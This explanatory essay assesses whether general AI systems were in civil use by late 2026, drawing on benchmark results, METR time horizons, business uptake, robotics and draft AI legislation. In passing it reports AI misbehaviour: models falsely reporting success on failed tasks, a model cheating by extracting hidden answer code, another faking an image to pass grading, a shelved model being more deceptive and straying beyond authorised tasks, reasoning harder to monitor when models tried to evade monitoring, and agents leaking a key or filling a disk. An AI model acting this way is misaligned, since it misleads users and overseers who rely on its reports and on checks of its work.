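Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

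The next wait may be longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees may be more likely than calm ones to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence of how capable the unreleased models are. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

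Some of the people Mills spoke to would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products that draw on them, for instance in science or business. A drug company could then buy a promising molecule without using the model that designed it. But people outside the companies couldn't give the model problems that the products didn't cover, and being able to do that is most of what makes a general system useful. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. This makes it harder to show that an even stronger model is safe to release.

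### What 70% means over ten steps

Errors add up over the steps of an office job just as they do over a chain of narrow services. If a system gets each step right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). To complete all ten 70% of the time, it would need to get each step right 96.5% of the time.

A supervisor improves the odds. Suppose a person checks every step, catches every error and lets the system retry each failed step once. Each step then succeeds 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²), and the whole job succeeds 39% of the time. With two retries per step, the job succeeds 76% of the time. However, the person has to make at least ten checks and might have finished sooner by doing the job alone.

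In practice, errors tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks it always completes need no supervisor if the customer can identify them beforehand. Banks could rely on their cheque readers in the 1990s because the machines passed doubtful cheques to a clerk.

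### Results on whole jobs

Several recent tests use complete pieces of work instead of separate questions. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's guidelines, collecting receipts from an email account, matching them to bank charges and filling in an old-fashioned web form. Partway through, a new email changes what the system should claim. The system can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another AI model.

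The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, while the completion score counts only tasks that are entirely correct. In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of the tasks. None of the models compared by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without the internet. The score includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 72.6% of those tasks. Customers usually care more about completion, because an accounts department may still return an expense claim with 26 of its 27 details right, or pay the wrong amount.

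The systems tested in June handled buttons, menus and code well. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their results. They spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own mistakes. Some also did damage. One uploaded a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key, and another filled up a computer's disk with audio files although it had seen how little space was left. OpenAI says Astra is better at following earlier instructions and asking questions when the answer matters. On the company's own test of risky computer tasks, Astra caused unintended harm in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

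*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests office tasks that involve several online services. For example, two meetings clash, and the system has to find the company's policy on which takes priority, rename the other one, and post a summary with the right reference numbers to the right channel. Software checks only the final state of every application and gives no partial credit. A system that emails the whole company to reach one person fails.

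The best score was 9.9% in April 2026, and Astra reached 41.4% in September. Employees of the automation company Zapier, who designed the test, deliberately made the tasks harder with misleading records and conflicting rules, so neither score is the share of ordinary office chores that AI can do. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even one of Anthropic's smallest models scored 97%.

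A worse problem for customers is that the models often reported success when they had failed. Opus 4.7 failed 90.1% of the tasks and reported success in 72% of those failures, or about 65% of all tasks. Assuming it also reported success on the 9.9% it completed, about 13% of its success reports were correct. OpenAI reports that Astra makes fewer false statements about its own abilities than Sol did, but customers would also need to know how often it wrongly reports that a job is done.

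*Agents' Last Exam* uses tasks that professionals supplied. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that the systems operate real software and that graders compare the resulting files with hidden reference answers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on 122 of these tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them and Astra passed 42.6%. Astra's average score was higher, at 73.1%, presumably because the average includes credit for partly correct work. This would again show a gap between nearly correct and correct work.

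The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether a client would pay for the work. Its 240 projects are real freelance commissions, such as product animations, floor plans and jewellery designs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human judges count the AI's work as a success only if it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

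The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, within a year. The model had up to 24 hours and $150 of computing for each project, and a second copy criticised its work. That result predates Fable 5.2 and Astra, so today's best models would probably do better.

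| Test | What counts as success | Earlier best | More recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Every checkpoint in a long computer task | 20.6% (Opus 4.8, June 2026) | No completion rate for Astra |
| AutomationBench | The right data in every application | 9.9% (Opus 4.7, April 2026) | 41.4% (Astra, September 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Output that meets the hidden reference | – | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
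| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (Fable 5, 2026) |

AI is improving quickly on such tests, but full marks would not mean that it could take over a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in tests like the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want when they don't know themselves, and talk them out of bad ideas.

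### How long a task AI can handle

METR measures reliability by the length of task a model can handle. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results to estimate the chance of success at any task length, and finds the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

In September, Astra's figures were 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. A rough extrapolation, using a curve fitted to the logarithm of task length, suggests that Astra would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 18 minutes and 95% of the time on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish figures for 99% because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

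METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The jump from 12 hours to a working week may come from the new tasks rather than from any change in Astra. METR had warned that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

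A model that can finish a week-long task can't necessarily do an employee's work for a week. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with a clear goal and an automatic check. METR also compares models with somebody new to the project, like a contractor on the first day, because experienced employees know things that the instructions leave out. Passing the check may not mean the model did the work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat more often than any other public model tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's result depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

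The models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but the results support Goertzel's complaint that AI does the work it is given and doesn't supply the ideas.

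A task's length isn't always a good guide to its difficulty either. Success fell sharply on longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but on the Remote Labor Index it did not fall as the time a professional had needed increased. The Center for AI Safety notes that models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. Employers therefore can't assume that AI will manage short office tasks and leave the long ones to people.

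In the most direct recent test, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. One research group's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but these involve analysing data and writing reports, which should suit a language model.

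### Uptake

According to the United Nations panel, over a billion people use conversational AI every week. In official surveys, a minority of businesses report using AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. In August 2025 the US Census Bureau put the share of American businesses using AI to produce goods or services at 9.7%, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023.

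Both surveys are older than Astra, so current figures are probably higher. Neither survey measures the use of general systems. Eurostat counts image recognition and self-moving robots as AI, so a factory with a camera that spots faulty bottles is an AI user even if nobody there has used a chatbot. The American question could miss a firm whose staff use a chatbot every day for their emails, because the firm may not think of that as producing goods or services.

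Personal agents are the newest way for the public to use general systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to customers paying $20 a month.

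Meta's rival agent, Muse, has grown quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is nearly 3% of the two countries' population, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many people came back or trusted Muse to spend their money.

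Companies also seem to be paying people to work with AI. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it suggests that AI creates work as well as replacing it. But the result fits the Remote Labor Index scores. If an AI system can deliver acceptable work on fewer than one in six projects, a client still needs somebody to do the rest and tell good results from bad.

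### Already in civil use, or only under supervision?

There is a strong case that general systems are already in civil use. Anyone with a subscription can give Astra a contract, a spreadsheet and a holiday to plan, and it will attempt all three without a programmer's help. That was impossible with MYCIN or XCON. Supervised use still counts as use, because companies check their junior employees' work too. Digital was using XCON even though its staff checked the system's diagrams for every computer.

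The opposing case is that the public has only partial versions, which depend on a person to be useful. OpenAI's controls for businesses can require approval before Astra takes a consequential step and can limit it to chosen websites and applications. The comparison with junior employees is also weaker than it looks. A good trainee admits when work is unfinished, learns from each correction, and needs much less checking after a year. Opus 4.7 usually reported success when it had failed, and today's models improve mainly when their developers train new ones.

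The time it takes to check an AI's work explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, checking the AI's version takes ten minutes, and the person has to start from scratch if the AI fails. At Astra's 41.4% success rate on AutomationBench, the job takes an average of 10 + 0.586 × 60 minutes, or about 45, which saves 15 minutes. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average rises to about 65 minutes, longer than the job would take without the AI. In general, the system saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time a person needs to do the job.

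By this reasoning, civil use should already be common where checking is quick, as with a translated email or a program that comes with good tests. It should spread more slowly where checking means redoing most of the work, as with an audit. Another AI model can't always do the checking. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was a crude, untextured shape.

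The public therefore uses general assistants routinely, and this is real use even though people supervise the work. But a company can't yet hand a varied office job to one of these systems and leave it unsupervised.

### Physical work

Driverless cars show that a machine can work safely enough for the public without being general. In February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. Driving is one task, so these cars are narrow AI by the usual definition, but they cope with far more of the real world than a chess program does, including cyclists, roadworks and pedestrians who step out without looking.

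Waymo makes the task easier by mapping each area in detail before it offers rides there, but unforeseen situations still cause trouble. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many of the company's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request to remote staff for confirmation, and too many requests arrived at once. Because the power cut affected many cars at the same time, a low average failure rate did little to prevent the disruption.

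Robot vacuum cleaners are reliable but narrow, while robots meant for general housework have needed a good deal of human help. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do on its own. A customer who accepted this would be paying partly for a person's labour and letting a stranger see inside their home.

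Research robots have become more general. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it didn't always succeed. This is much closer to Wozniak's coffee test than anything robots could do when he proposed it. But the robot didn't have to talk to a householder or find out what was missing.

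Astra's progress doesn't transfer directly to this kind of work, because Astra operates software, where it can undo many mistakes and retry a task thousands of times in training. A robot can't undo dropping a cup, and each practice attempt in a real kitchen takes real time. General systems are therefore much nearer to civil use in offices than in kitchens, as Simon expected in 1960.

### What the law allows

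The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that companies can build into many different products. Astra clearly meets this definition, whether or not it is AGI, and so did much weaker models.

The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times as many. It requires the developer of such a model to assess and reduce the risks. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they measure the computation used in training instead of ability, so a more efficient developer could build an equally capable model and stay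 below them. The Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release.

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

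The proposals would affect customers differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which could delay public access. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. For example, if a personal agent emptied a stranger's account by mistake, its developer might have to pay. This liability could make companies more cautious about what they let agents do, but it might also make the public more willing to use agents.

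The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. If the length of task that models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times by then.

Rules about release don't necessarily cover a model that stays inside the company. The EU's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which may exempt some of the models Mills describes. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to covering internal models, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies.
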